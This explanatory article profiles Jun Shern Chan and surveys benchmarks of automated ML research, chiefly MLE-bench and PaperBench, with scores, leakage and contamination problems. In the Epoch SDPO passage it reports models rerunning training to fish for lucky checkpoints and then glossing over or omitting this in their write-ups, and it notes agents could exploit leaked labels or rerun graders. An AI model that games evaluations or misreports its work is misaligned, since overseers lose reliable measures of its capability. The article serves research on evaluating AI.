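# Jun Shern Chan on Measuring AI's Capacity to Automate AI Research

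## Jun Shern Chan and the argument for measuring automated ML engineering

Jun Shern Chan, who also publishes as Chan Jun Shern, is an AI safety researcher who designs tests of what AI systems can do. He is the first-listed author of MLE-bench, a test OpenAI published in 2024 of how well AI systems do practical machine learning work. If AI systems could build better AI systems on their own, the technology might advance faster than people could understand or control it. Chan and his co-authors therefore argue that researchers should measure this ability early and publish the tools they use to measure it.

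Machine learning (ML) is the technique of having software learn from data instead of programming its behaviour by hand. ML engineering is the practical work of preparing data, training models, running experiments and fixing what fails. AI R&D is broader and includes all the research and engineering that produces better AI systems, as well as the choice of which problems to work on. Deciding that a training run was pointless and that the team should study something else is therefore part of AI R&D but not ML engineering, while fixing a stalled run is part of both.

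A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The systems discussed here are agents, which are language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) that work through a task in many steps, writing and running code without a person directing each step. An agent needs a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, prompts and a procedure. *When Agents Train Algorithms*, an explainer from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a typical loop in which the scaffold prompts the model to write code, runs the code, has the model write and run a check on the result, and repeats these steps until the solution works. Scaffolds vary greatly in quality. On one set of software tasks, OpenAI's model GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a better one, according to the company's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), which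 Chan co-wrote.

### From text games to research papers

Chan earned his first degree at Imperial College London and worked on sensor calibration for autonomous vehicles at Motional. He later did research at New York University, the University of California, Berkeley, and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Several of his early projects involved teaching models through human feedback. On his personal site, Chan lists a method that brought GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, to human-level summarization with 100 samples of written feedback. He also lists third place in a 2021 contest to build Minecraft agents, for an agent his team trained on human demonstrations and preference ratings.

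Chan built the 2023 MACHIAVELLI benchmark with Alexander Pan, Andy Zou and others. It measures how far agents deceive, seek power or otherwise behave unethically in pursuit of reward while playing choose-your-own-adventure text games. His next benchmarks tested what agents are able to do rather than what they tend to do. He made them as a contractor with OpenAI's Preparedness team, which tracks dangerous capabilities under a company policy called the Preparedness Framework.

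SWE-bench Verified, released in August 2024, removed faulty tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark by other researchers. The original gives an agent a codebase and a report of a real bug, then runs hidden tests on the agent's fix. Chan and his colleagues found that some tasks were nearly impossible. In one, the hidden test required a warning message whose exact wording appeared nowhere in the bug report. According to OpenAI, 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks, and the team discarded 68.3% of them, deliberately erring on the side of strictness. It kept 500 for the new version. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of these, compared with 16% on the original benchmark. Easier tasks could explain part of the increase, but scores also rose within each difficulty level, which fits the team's view that faulty tasks had made models look less capable than they were.

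Within eight months, the team went from testing agents on fixing software faults to releasing two benchmarks closer to AI research. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) entered agents in 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the best model for a given dataset. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), to which Chan was again a main contributor, had agents replicate 20 recent machine learning papers from scratch.

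By June 2025, Chan described himself as a member of technical staff on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team. The team's work was at least broadly related to his earlier subject. *Come and work with me on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team* (Heaton, 2025) lists whether models can "self-improve" among the team's questions, and Anthropic's recruitment notice *Research Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Emerging Risks)* gives the team's focus for 2026 as safety with "self-improving, highly autonomous" AI. It is unclear whether Chan was still there in 2026. His GitHub profile, JunShern, named no employer that August, though MLE-bench was still the first project on it.

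### Whose argument it is

Chan states his purpose most clearly on his website, where he writes that his recent work has been about evaluating the capabilities of frontier models (the most advanced of the day) "to enable clear-eyed governance". On this view, the people who make rules for AI should know what the systems can do and how fast that is changing. He appears to have no public essay, blog post or talk on automated AI research in his name alone.

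The fuller argument comes from papers with a dozen or so authors, and Chan is listed first on MLE-bench by chance. In slides for the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine learning conference, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues state that seven of the twelve authors contributed equally and that the order of their names is random. The slides do not name a presenter.

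There is still decent evidence that he shares the view. Chan, James Aung, Oliver Jaffe, Dane Sherburn and Giulio Starace were equal contributors to SWE-bench Verified, MLE-bench and PaperBench, so the group was stable and Chan was more than a minor contributor. PaperBench also restates the MLE-bench argument in new words, so he put his name to it twice in about six months. This evidence doesn't show who first framed the argument or how confident Chan is in any one step, so it is safest to attribute the argument to him and his co-authors together.

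### The argument

Chan and his co-authors do not set their reasoning out as a formal argument. Its parts sit in the introduction, the limitations section and the ethics statement of the MLE-bench paper. Put in order, they come to four premises:

1. Scored tasks can test core engineering skills that AI R&D requires.
2. A model that solves a large fraction of those tasks can probably carry out many open-ended ML tasks.
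3. Agents able to improve their own training code could advance frontier models much faster than human researchers do.
4. Safety, security and understanding may then fall behind.

From these the authors conclude that researchers should measure the ability early and make the tools public.

A Kaggle competition suits the opening premise because it comes with a stated problem, a dataset and a metric, so a program can grade any entry and compare it with human competitors' entries. To score well, an agent has to do much of the routine work of AI researchers. Chan and his co-authors mention preparing large multimodal datasets, managing long-running training scripts, and debugging poorly performing models. They call these "core competencies" and allow that there may be others. In the limitations section, they write that real AI R&D may not even start with a clear problem statement, and that working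 out which data and metric to use is part of the job.

Chan and colleagues believe that success in competitions would carry over to open-ended work, where nobody has fixed the method or the measure of success in advance. They write that a model that solved a large fraction of MLE-bench "likely possesses the capability to execute many open ...", but they don't give a number for "a large fraction". Some of the competitions already resemble open-ended work. Chan and colleagues count a few as open research problems, and among the hardest is a contest to detect ink in scans of ancient scrolls. Starace and colleagues make a parallel but more cautious claim about replicating papers, that a model with a high score on PaperBench would have "a non-trivial capacity" for real, open-ended research.

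The third premise concerns training code, the program that turns data and computing power into a finished model. If an agent improves that code, the next model will be more capable, and it can drive a more capable agent, which can then look for further improvements to the code. Chan and his co-authors write that agents able to do this could improve frontier models "significantly faster than human researchers". Starace and colleagues similarly distinguish agents that only replicate the best current techniques from agents that also repeatedly "refine and improve" them. They expect the second ability to speed up development.

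Chan and his co-authors worry that automated research could produce new models faster than people can understand what those models can do. Their ethics statement describes the risk that a model capable of "catastrophic harm or misuse" could arrive before the work needed to secure it (against theft, for instance), align it (get it to pursue the goals people intend) and control it. Starace and colleagues also worry about a lack of time, with developers introducing models after hardly any risk assessment, safety work or preparation by those who govern the technology.

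Every step in this argument is hedged with "likely", "could" or "risk". The paper describes a possibility serious enough to watch for, but gives no date or probability for it.

They also expect the same ability to bring considerable benefits. Agents that can do ML research could speed up science in fields such as healthcare and climate, and new products could bring economic growth. The agents could also speed up research on safety and alignment, a benefit that Starace and colleagues also point out. This bears on the fourth premise, because protection would not have to fall behind if agents advanced safety research as fast as capabilities. Chan and colleagues mention both effects but do not estimate which would be larger.

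That may be part of why their recommendation is so moderate. Chan and his co-authors ask other researchers to build more tests like MLE-bench, above all ones that resemble the daily work of people who train large language models, but they do not ask anyone to stop automating research. They released the MLE-bench code so that others could study agents with it, and to "increase transparency into acceleration risks at research labs". Unlike a company, which can watch its own agents improve, outsiders need a test that they can run themselves.

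### Why measure early

Chan and his co-authors thought that scores on MLE-bench might climb quickly, as they had on earlier programming benchmarks, "making it important to measure early". By 2024 one system had reached 96.3% on HumanEval, a popular set of short coding exercises, but, as they note, models had not automated the job of a software engineer. The exercises had become too easy to measure how far off that was. SWE-bench was meant to be harder, but scores on it soon climbed too. OpenAI reports that in early August 2024 the best agents solved 20% of the full set and 43% of a smaller, easier one.

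A benchmark is informative only between the point when every model fails it and the point when its scores stop distinguishing between models or stop reflecting real skill. Researchers who start measuring late miss the early progress and have less evidence of how fast models are improving. The informative period can be short. OpenAI released Chan's earlier benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, and withdrew its support eighteen months later in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It cited growing contamination, which inflates scores when a model has seen the tasks or their solutions during training, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

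Starting early also leaves time to find mistakes in a test, and this group worried about mistakes that make models look weaker than they are. Repairing SWE-bench had doubled GPT-4o's score with no change to the model. In the ICLR slides, Chan and colleagues report similar trouble with MLE-bench. They write that agents do not "just work", and that testers have to keep adjusting the scaffold, the instructions and the computing environment and can easily underestimate a model in the process. Some agents ended their runs early, and some did not account for how much time or disk space they had. A company that treats a low score as a sign that a model is safe needs to know whether the set-up caused the low score.

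On the last slide, Chan and colleagues conclude that, as of 2025, agents were better than many people thought but were not yet solving the hardest competitions, which require novel research. The closing line is "AI-developing-AI is quickly improving". The main support for it in the slides is a comparison of models on the same scaffold, in which OpenAI's o1-preview earned Kaggle medals at about twice the rate of GPT-4o.

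## What MLE-bench measures and how its scores have risen

A high MLE-bench score may be evidence that an agent has the engineering skills AI R&D requires. The strength of that evidence depends on what the competitions demand, how the benchmark grades submissions, and whether an agent could win a medal without those skills.

### Competitions and medals

Chan and colleagues began with 5,673 completed Kaggle competitions. They dropped the "Community Competitions", which Kaggle vets less strictly, leaving 586. They selected 75 of these by hand, plus seven more for developers to practise on. At least two ML engineers screened each choice. A competition had to require modern ML and have a description complete enough to work from. The team also avoided datasets widely used outside Kaggle.

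The engineers then estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution, excluding model training time. They rated 22 competitions as low complexity (under two hours), 38 as medium (two to ten hours) and 15 as high (more than ten hours). Testers who cannot afford the full benchmark can run MLE-bench Lite, which consists of the 22 low-complexity competitions.

Kaggle gives competitors training data with the correct answers and test data without them, and it often keeps the test answers secret even after a contest ends. In those cases, Chan and colleagues made a new test set from the public training data, usually by setting aside 10% of it. Some of these sets are tiny. The scroll contest, for example, supplied only three training samples, so the team moved one into the test set and left two for agents to learn from.

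In the standard set-up, an agent has 24 hours and a machine with a single Nvidia A10 GPU (GPUs are the chips used to train most ML models). It must train a model and submit a file of that model's predictions. It may not fill in answers from its own knowledge or look up other people's solutions. The agent can use a tool to check whether its file is valid but sees no score, whereas human competitors can often submit up to five entries a day and see a score for each. The benchmark's grading code then scores the file locally and finds where it would have placed in Kaggle's final ranking.

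Medals depend on that place. In a contest with 1,000 teams, bronze means the top 100, silver the top 50 and gold the top 12. In a contest with 250 teams, the top 100 also earn bronze, so an agent has to beat only 60% of the field instead of 90%. The headline score, the medal rate, is the percentage of attempts that earn at least bronze. A perfect score would be extraordinary for a person, since only nine people had won medals in 75 different Kaggle competitions by October 2024.

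### The first results

The best agent in 2024 was o1-preview with AIDE, which had a medal rate of 16.9%. AIDE is a scaffold built for Kaggle competitions. It drafts many solutions and keeps improving the promising ones. With the same scaffold, GPT-4o reached 8.7%, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 7.6% and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B 3.0%. o1-preview won medals in 34.3% of attempts at low-complexity competitions but in only about a tenth of attempts at the others.

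Many of the failures were basic. Only 55% of GPT-4o's attempts with AIDE produced a valid file, although the agent could use the checking tool without limit. Agents also ran commands that overloaded the machine's memory or disk, which ended their runs.

Chan and colleagues also ran GPT-4o with two general-purpose scaffolds. Its medal rate fell to 4.4% with OpenHands and 0.8% with MLAB. The share of valid files fell much less, to 52% and 44%, so the drop in medals came mostly from worse solutions. OpenHands and MLAB tended to stop early, sometimes within minutes, while AIDE kept prompting the model to improve its score. MLAB also often opened files thousands of lines long, which filled the model's context window.

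The gap supports the warning in the authors' slides about underestimating models. A tester who used only MLAB would have concluded that GPT-4o almost never wins a medal, although the same model could win about ten times as often with AIDE. The 16.9% for o1-preview was also an underestimate. In May 2025, a later scaffold called R&D-Agent reached 22.4% with the same model on OpenAI's public leaderboard.

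### More attempts, time and hardware

An agent can also do better if it gets several attempts. Chan and colleagues measured this with pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k attempts at a competition wins a medal. If an agent has made n runs at a competition and c of them won medals, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

and the benchmark averages this over all the competitions. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain no winner. Suppose that 2 of 16 runs won medals. A single run picked at random misses both winners 14 times out of 16, so pass@1 is 12.5%. There are 12,870 ways to pick eight runs from the 16, and 3,003 of them miss both winners, so pass@8 is 1 − 3,003/12,870, or about 77%.

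Across the whole benchmark, o1-preview won a medal in 16.9% of competitions when given one attempt (pass@1) and 34.1% when given eight (pass@8). If its chance of a medal had been 16.9% in every competition, eight independent attempts would have raised the score to about 77%. The much smaller rise means its medals were concentrated in certain competitions and it rarely or never won one in most of the others.

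In their slides, Chan and colleagues defend pass@k by arguing that people can run many attempts and pick the best one when a task has an automatic metric. But pass@k counts a success if any attempt would have won a medal, while an agent has to pick one without seeing the test answers. When GPT-4o had 100 hours per competition instead of 24, its medal rate rose from 8.7% to 11.8%, but the medal count occasionally fell during the run because AIDE had replaced a winning solution with a worse one.

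Adding GPUs did not clearly improve the GPT-4o agent's score. It scored 9.1% with no GPU, 8.7% with one and 10.2% with two, and these differences are within the margin of error. The team read several logs from the runs with two GPUs and found no attempt to use the second.

### Two tests for contamination

Kaggle's competitions and many of their winning solutions are public, so a model may have been trained on them. Chan and colleagues tested GPT-4o for this contamination in two ways.

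The team first measured how familiar the model was with each competition's main page and its five most popular discussion posts, which were mostly winners' explanations of their methods. A language model assigns a probability to each successive piece of a text, and these probabilities tend to be higher for text it saw in training, so their average can serve as a measure of familiarity. The team found no correlation between familiarity and performance.

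They then rewrote all 75 descriptions to remove Kaggle's name, the competition's name and anything else the agent did not need. GPT-4o scored 8.5% with the original descriptions and 8.4% with the rewritten ones, which counts against the idea that it was matching famous contests to memorized answers. But the test is fairly coarse, because the margins of error allow for an effect of about two percentage points. The rewriting also did not change the data. For example, the rewritten description of a chemistry contest still specifies a column called "scalar_coupling_constant", which a model might well recognize.

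Both tests used GPT-4o, so their results may not hold for later models, which could have trained on more of Kaggle or memorized more of it. Chan and colleagues say their findings guarantee nothing about future models, and they suggest adding new competitions regularly. They also found that agents won medals in contests from 2013 to 2022 but struggled with more recent ones. Newer contests are often harder, and either that or contamination could explain the pattern.

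### The rise to 61%

The medal rate has risen quickly since 2024. These are selected entries from OpenAI's leaderboard up to mid-February 2026. The AIDE scores differ slightly from those in the original paper.

| Date | Scaffold | Model | Hours | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024 | AIDE | GPT-4o | 24 | 8.6% |
| Oct 2024 | AIDE | o1-preview | 24 | 17.1% |
| May 2025 | R&D-Agent | o1-preview | 24 | 22.4% |
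| Aug 2025 | R&D-Agent | o3 and GPT-4.1 | 24 | 30.2% |
| Sep 2025 | R&D-Agent | GPT-5 | 12 | 35.1% |
| Dec 2025 | ML-Master 2.0 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 24 | 56.4% |
| Jan 2026 | PiEvolve | mainly Gemini 3 Pro | 24 | 61.3% |
| Feb 2026 | MLEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro | 12 | 61.3% |
| Feb 2026 | Disarray (leakage noted) | four models together | 24 | 77.8% |

Scores also rose on the harder competitions. MLEvolve won medals in 42% of its attempts at high-complexity competitions, about four times the rate of o1-preview with AIDE. In June 2026, its developers reported a further increase, with a medal rate of 65.3% using the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, and all of the agent's submissions were valid (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2026, *MLEvolve*).

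Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* that the official leaderboard has since paused submissions after complaints about whether the results were fair and comparable, so newer models have no official score.

### Label leakage

Disarray's 77.8% is well above the other scores, but the leaderboard marks the entry as using label leakage, a flaw in a task's files that reveals the correct answers. In one of the benchmark's competitions, "random-acts-of-pizza", the agent has to predict whether someone who asked for a free pizza online received one. The data include a column, "giver_username_if_known", for the name of the person who gave the pizza, so a name there means the request succeeded. An agent that notices this can make perfect predictions without learning what makes a request persuasive.

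OpenAI lists similar leaks in three other competitions. In one, a gesture-recognition task, the test files contain the labels. The four competitions make up 5.3% of the benchmark, so these leaks can add at most 5.3 percentage points to a medal rate. Disarray leads the best unmarked entries by about 16 points, so most of its lead must have another source. It combined models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which may have helped. Grading happens on the tester's own machine, so any entry's scaffold could also have run the grader after each attempt and kept whatever raised the test score. Disarray's code is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much each factor contributed.

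An unmarked entry may also be affected by leakage, because OpenAI adds the mark only when a team reports the leakage itself. Jin and colleagues describe another route for leakage that the mark does not cover. Some scaffolds search the web while they work and could find the winning write-up for the competition they are attempting. Others, including MLEvolve, consult a stored collection of advice drawn partly from competition sites, and the developers of such collections typically do not report whether they left out the benchmark's own competitions.

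MLE-bench has other known faults. In three of the low-complexity competitions, the top human score is barely better than the median, so a tiny change in an agent's score can decide whether it gets a medal. In the chemistry contest, a file is missing the structures of the test molecules, which makes the task harder than it should be.

OpenAI has left all these faults in place so that new scores stay comparable with old ones, and it has asked teams to keep including the faulty competitions. It promised to fix the faults together in a second version. That version does not seem to have appeared by October 2026, when Jin and colleagues still described the benchmark as the original set of 75 competitions.

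### Better models or better scaffolds

A few leaderboard entries use the same model with different scaffolds. With o1-preview, R&D-Agent scored 22.4%, about five points more than AIDE. Two scaffolds that used DeepSeek-R1 for 12 hours scored 29.3% and 36.4%. With Gemini 3 Pro as the main model and the same time limit, PiEvolve scored 52.0% and MLEvolve 61.3%. In these cases, a better scaffold seems to have added roughly five to nine points.

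Changing the model while keeping the scaffold also raised scores. AIDE's medal rate doubled when it switched from GPT-4o to o1-preview. R&D-Agent's rose from 22.4% with o1-preview to 35.1% with GPT-5, even though the later run had half as much time. Some of R&D-Agent's gain may have come from improvements to its scaffold between the two entries.

Du and colleagues removed parts of their scaffold one at a time and reran it on the 22 Lite competitions. The full version won medals in 81.8% of them. Without its memory of earlier attempts, it won in 68.2%, or three fewer competitions, and replacing its search method with a simpler one had the same effect. Even the weakened versions scored nearly twice as high as o1-preview with AIDE had on the same competitions. This suggests that the newer model contributed a lot, although much of the newer scaffold was still in place.

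Advice from past contests can produce large gains without cheating. Jin and colleagues gave an agent lessons from 148 earlier Kaggle competitions and tested it on 12 others, after excluding any source that the test competitions could have influenced. The agent's average score, scaled to make contests comparable, more than doubled. Some of the apparent AI progress on the leaderboard may therefore be human Kaggle expertise that developers have collected and given to agents.

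The whole rise from 17% to 61% cannot be divided between models and scaffolds, because the leaderboard has no run of a 2026 model with the original AIDE, or of o1-preview with a 2026 scaffold. Teams also used different hardware. MLEvolve reached 65.3% in half the standard time, but it ran on an Nvidia H200, a far more powerful chip than the A10 in the standard set-up.

### Comparison with human competitors

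A medal on MLE-bench is meant to show that an agent would have placed among the top human teams, but the humans were scored on Kaggle's test set and the agent on a rebuilt one. Kulibaba, Pakhomov and colleagues (2025), in *KompeteAI*, argue that this distorts the comparison. They submitted agents' predictions to Kaggle itself for Lite competitions that still accept late entries. AIDE with o1-preview won medals in 20% of the competitions on MLE-bench's test sets but in only 7% on Kaggle's. R&D-Agent with the same model fell from 27% to 13%. All six agents they tested did worse on Kaggle, and the competitions where an agent won medals on MLE-bench hardly overlapped with those where it won them on Kaggle.

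These percentages represent only three medals against one, and four against two, in about 15 competitions, and each agent ran only once. The comparison also comes from researchers promoting their own benchmark. Still, the difference was in the same direction every time, and the lack of overlap suggests that many medals depend on which test examples an agent happens to get.

Chan and colleagues had anticipated the problem and checked that Kaggle's example submissions scored similarly on the old and new test sets, and that gold-medal submissions gave results consistent with the human ranking. They therefore expected scores to be comparable, "especially on average". These checks can catch a test set that is much too easy or too hard, but an agent near the bronze threshold could still fall on either side of it. In the slides, they say more bluntly that the comparison with humans is "not apples-to-apples".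 The medal rate is better for comparing agents with one another, since they all face the same rebuilt tests.

Older contests may also overstate agents' ability, because the original competitors did not have today's models and software. Kulibaba and colleagues therefore collected 11 competitions from 2024 and 2025, in which people and agents had nearly the same tools. No agent won a medal in these contests. The best agent, KompeteAI, beat 14% of human competitors, compared with about 48% in the older contests. The agents had only six hours and ran on either Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small, inexpensive model, or DeepSeek-R1, so the result is a poor guide to how the stronger agents of 2026 would perform.

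## Whether engineering scores show research ability

Chan and his co-authors acknowledge that Kaggle supplies the clear problem, clean data and metric that AI researchers often have to work out for themselves. An automatically graded benchmark can hardly avoid this difference from real research. The team dropped any competition whose grading they could not replicate, which ruled out problems without an objective score.

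They reply that the competitions still exercise core skills. That is a good reason to think the benchmark measures engineering, but it doesn't show that a strong engineer can also do open-ended research. They also claim that a high-scoring model could likely execute many open-ended ML tasks. Nobody could test this while agents were winning few medals, but the best agents of 2026 win medals in most of their attempts, so researchers can now compare those scores with results on less structured work.

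PaperBench, a later benchmark by Chan and much of the same team, partly meets their call for tests closer to the work of training large language models. It uses current research papers instead of Kaggle contests, many of which Starace and colleagues consider dated and relatively simple. But the conference classifies only four of the 20 papers under large language models.

### Replicating papers

In PaperBench, an agent has to reproduce the experiments in a paper that the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) selected for a talk or a "Spotlight". The agent receives the paper and clarifications from its authors, and writes all the code from scratch. It can browse the web but may not look at the authors' code. Starace and colleagues estimate that reproducing each paper would take a human expert at least several days.

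The agent must deliver a script that runs all its experiments. The team copies the agent's files to a fresh machine and runs the script there, which helps graders tell real results from numbers the agent wrote into its files.

For each paper, the team and one of the paper's authors wrote a rubric, a tree that divides the replication into smaller and smaller requirements. The 20 trees end in 8,316 "leaf" requirements, each of which an attempt either passes or fails. Some leaves concern whether the code looks correct, some whether an experiment ran, and some whether its result matches the paper. The agent never sees the rubric. Each branch gets the weighted average of the scores directly below it:

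$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Suppose a rubric has a main experiment with weight 3 and a follow-up with weight 1. In the main experiment, the agent writes correct code (weight 1) and runs it (weight 1) but gets the wrong result (weight 2), so that branch scores 2/4, or 0.5. In the follow-up, it writes correct code (weight 1) but never gets the result (weight 3), so that branch scores 0.25. The replication score is (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.25)/4, or about 44%, although the agent has reproduced no results. Partial credit makes gradual progress visible, but a middling score can come mostly from code that looks right.

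Grading one attempt by hand can take tens of hours, so OpenAI's o3-mini model does it for about $66. To check this automated judge, the team graded attempts at five papers by hand and compared their verdicts with the judge's. The judge had an F1 score of 0.83, while random guessing scored 0.49 and a perfect judge would score 1. F1 combines the share of the judge's passes that are correct with the share of true passes that it finds. The judge is therefore useful but makes a fair number of mistakes on individual requirements.

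In the main set-up in 2025, the best agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, and the other four models scored below 10%. Most models often stopped early, reporting either that they had finished or that they had met a problem they could not solve. When the team removed the option to stop and changed the prompts, o1 rose to 24.4% but Claude fell to 16.1%. As with MLE-bench, changing the scaffold could change which model scored highest.

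Starace and colleagues also recruited eight people who had or were working towards a PhD in machine learning. On three papers, the best of three human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1. o1 led at first because it wrote a lot of code quickly, but its score mostly levelled off after the first hour, and the humans were ahead after a day. The comparison somewhat favours the humans, because their figure uses the best of three attempts while o1's is an average.

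Newer scores are scarce and hard to interpret. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, lists one model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, at 63.5%. That is well above the PhDs' score, but the listing doesn't show whether the model took the full test or PaperBench Code-Dev, a cheaper version that grades the code without running it. With the same scaffold, o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev but 24.4% on the full test, and its scores on the two versions correlated only weakly across papers.

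Even a perfect replication wouldn't show that an agent can choose a research question or invent a method. The agent also has the paper's results to check against, so if its own numbers don't roughly match, it can assume there is a bug and keep looking. A researcher testing a new idea can't tell so easily whether the code is wrong or the idea is bad.

### Inventing methods

Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *MLRC-BENCH*, tested invention with seven contests from research conferences. The problems included predicting rainfall from satellite data and making a trained model forget part of its training data. The researchers chose contests that standard methods would not solve. An agent starts with a working baseline and may change only the method. Its score is the share of the gap between the baseline and the best human entry that it closes:

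$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{agent} - \text{baseline}}{\text{top human} - \text{baseline}}$$

If the baseline is 60% accurate and the best human entry is 80% accurate, an agent that reaches 62% scores 10. The best agent, which used an experimental version of Google's Gemini, averaged 9.3 even though the researchers counted only the best of its eight attempts. Most of that came from the rainfall contest, where it scored 43.1, and it averaged below 4 on the other six.

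When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o ideas from leading papers and top human entries, its average fell from 5.4 to 3.5, so a shortage of ideas was not the only problem. The agents also ran on MLAB, the scaffold with which GPT-4o won almost no medals on MLE-bench. They were weak at engineering by the standards of 2026, so we can't infer from their failure whether agents that are strong at engineering would fail too.

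*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) offers a better comparison because it tested models that do well on Kaggle. It has 140 tasks in 12 areas of machine learning. In each task, an agent has to improve one component, such as a training objective, and the benchmark checks the new method in at least three settings. The agent can see the code of at least three strong human methods, but it cannot change the grading code or win by training a much larger model.

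On each measure, the worst human method scores 0 and the best scores 50. The researchers combine settings with a geometric mean, so a method that scores 90 in one of two settings and 10 in the other gets 30, rather than the 50 that an ordinary average would give. The best human methods averaged 42.6 across the areas. They fell short of 50 because different methods won on different measures. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 36.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 34.9. Agents scored higher than the best human methods in some areas, including robotics, where Claude scored 45.6 and the human methods scored 41.7.

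The MLEvolve scaffold also used Gemini 3.1 Pro when it won medals in 65.3% of its attempts on MLE-bench. The same model can therefore win medals in most Kaggle attempts and still usually fail to improve on established methods. The conditions differed, though, because MLEvolve searched for up to 12 hours per contest, while Lyu and colleagues allowed only three test runs. When they gave Gemini many more attempts on a few tasks, its results improved on the simpler ones but soon levelled off, and on a harder deep-learning task it stayed below the best human method.

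Lyu and colleagues also compared invention with engineering directly by telling agents either to devise a new method or to tune an existing one. The weaker models did better when tuning, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did about equally well either way. The gap between the two skills may therefore be smaller in stronger models.

One of their experiments comes close to what Chan and his co-authors had asked for. On five tasks about training language models, agents could divide a fixed computing budget among trial runs of different sizes, as researchers do. Most did worse this way than with a fixed set of runs, and only GPT-5.4 improved. Choosing which experiments to run seems to have been hard in itself.

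*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models tried to match one recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). In SDPO, a model in training learns from its own earlier mistakes. The two models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had not seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours to find a training method that would beat a strong baseline.

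Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain over the baseline after adjusting for its method's slower training, or 35% by a more generous measure. This gain seems to have come from techniques it already knew. Fable's method did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable described this in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned it only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left it out of its own.

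Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training still did not match its results. GPT-6 Astra did best, partially reconstructing SDPO, while Claude Fable 5.1 tried to build it and gave up after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out both remain bottlenecks. If so, skill at Kaggle does not guarantee skill at even the engineering side of research. However, the experiment covers only one invention, and Owen and Bye add that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have.

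### Open-ended research

All of these tests still give agents a number to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave them none in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers and asked people who wrote those papers to review the agents' work as if for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model expects. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each, with $3,000 for its running costs and further credit for GPUs.

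The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty GPU set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. This surprised the researchers' collaborators, since nine of the 11 who answered had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. But the reviewers scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents began with sensible hypotheses, similar to those of the human authors, but dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised. In response, the agents added caveats to their claims instead of redesigning the experiments, and they finished with more than half of their model budgets unspent.

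Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had done the work and may have preferred their own approach to the question. But the failures do not seem limited to one model or scaffold, because GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly all the same mistakes when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's own scaffold.

In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), an agent chose its own topics and wrote five papers. AI reviewers rated the papers borderline or better for workshops, which have lower standards than a main conference, and gave them low marks for novelty. No human reviewers checked those ratings. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) describes a newer benchmark in which agents design their own experiments and measures of success, which is close to what Kaggle leaves out. It reports that all five models tested fell below the target.

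### Advances that agents have made

On the other side, Kirgis and colleagues describe two AI systems whose papers passed peer review in 2025. A conference workshop accepted one of three papers by AI Scientist-v2, and a leading language-processing conference accepted a paper by a system called Zochi, which had human help with the manuscript. Acceptance is weak evidence, however, because developers can submit many papers and report only the successes, and because reviewers often disagree. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, about half of those accepted by one committee were rejected by the other.

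The results from 2026 are stronger, and many come from "speedruns", contests to train a small model to a set standard as fast as possible. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes a two-day run in which an agent tried about 700 changes to training code written by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. About 20 worked, and together they cut training time by roughly 11%. Karpathy had not found these changes himself. AI systems also contributed to four recent records in a public speedrun to train a model to GPT-2's standard.

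Most such gains come from trying many small adjustments, but there are exceptions. According to *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, Fable used new ideas to set a record in a contest to train an image classifier, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly tuned the existing solution. It is unclear how much such ideas matter outside the contest. The company Prime Intellect ran 153 speedruns with 18 models, and its *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* does not express strong confidence that the resulting methods would work at larger scale or be useful in real training.

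Agents have also done real development work. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol carried out the later stages of Luna's training from a fairly vague prompt. OpenAI estimated that this saved its researchers several weeks, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that the company's 81-page technical report on Sol does not mention it.

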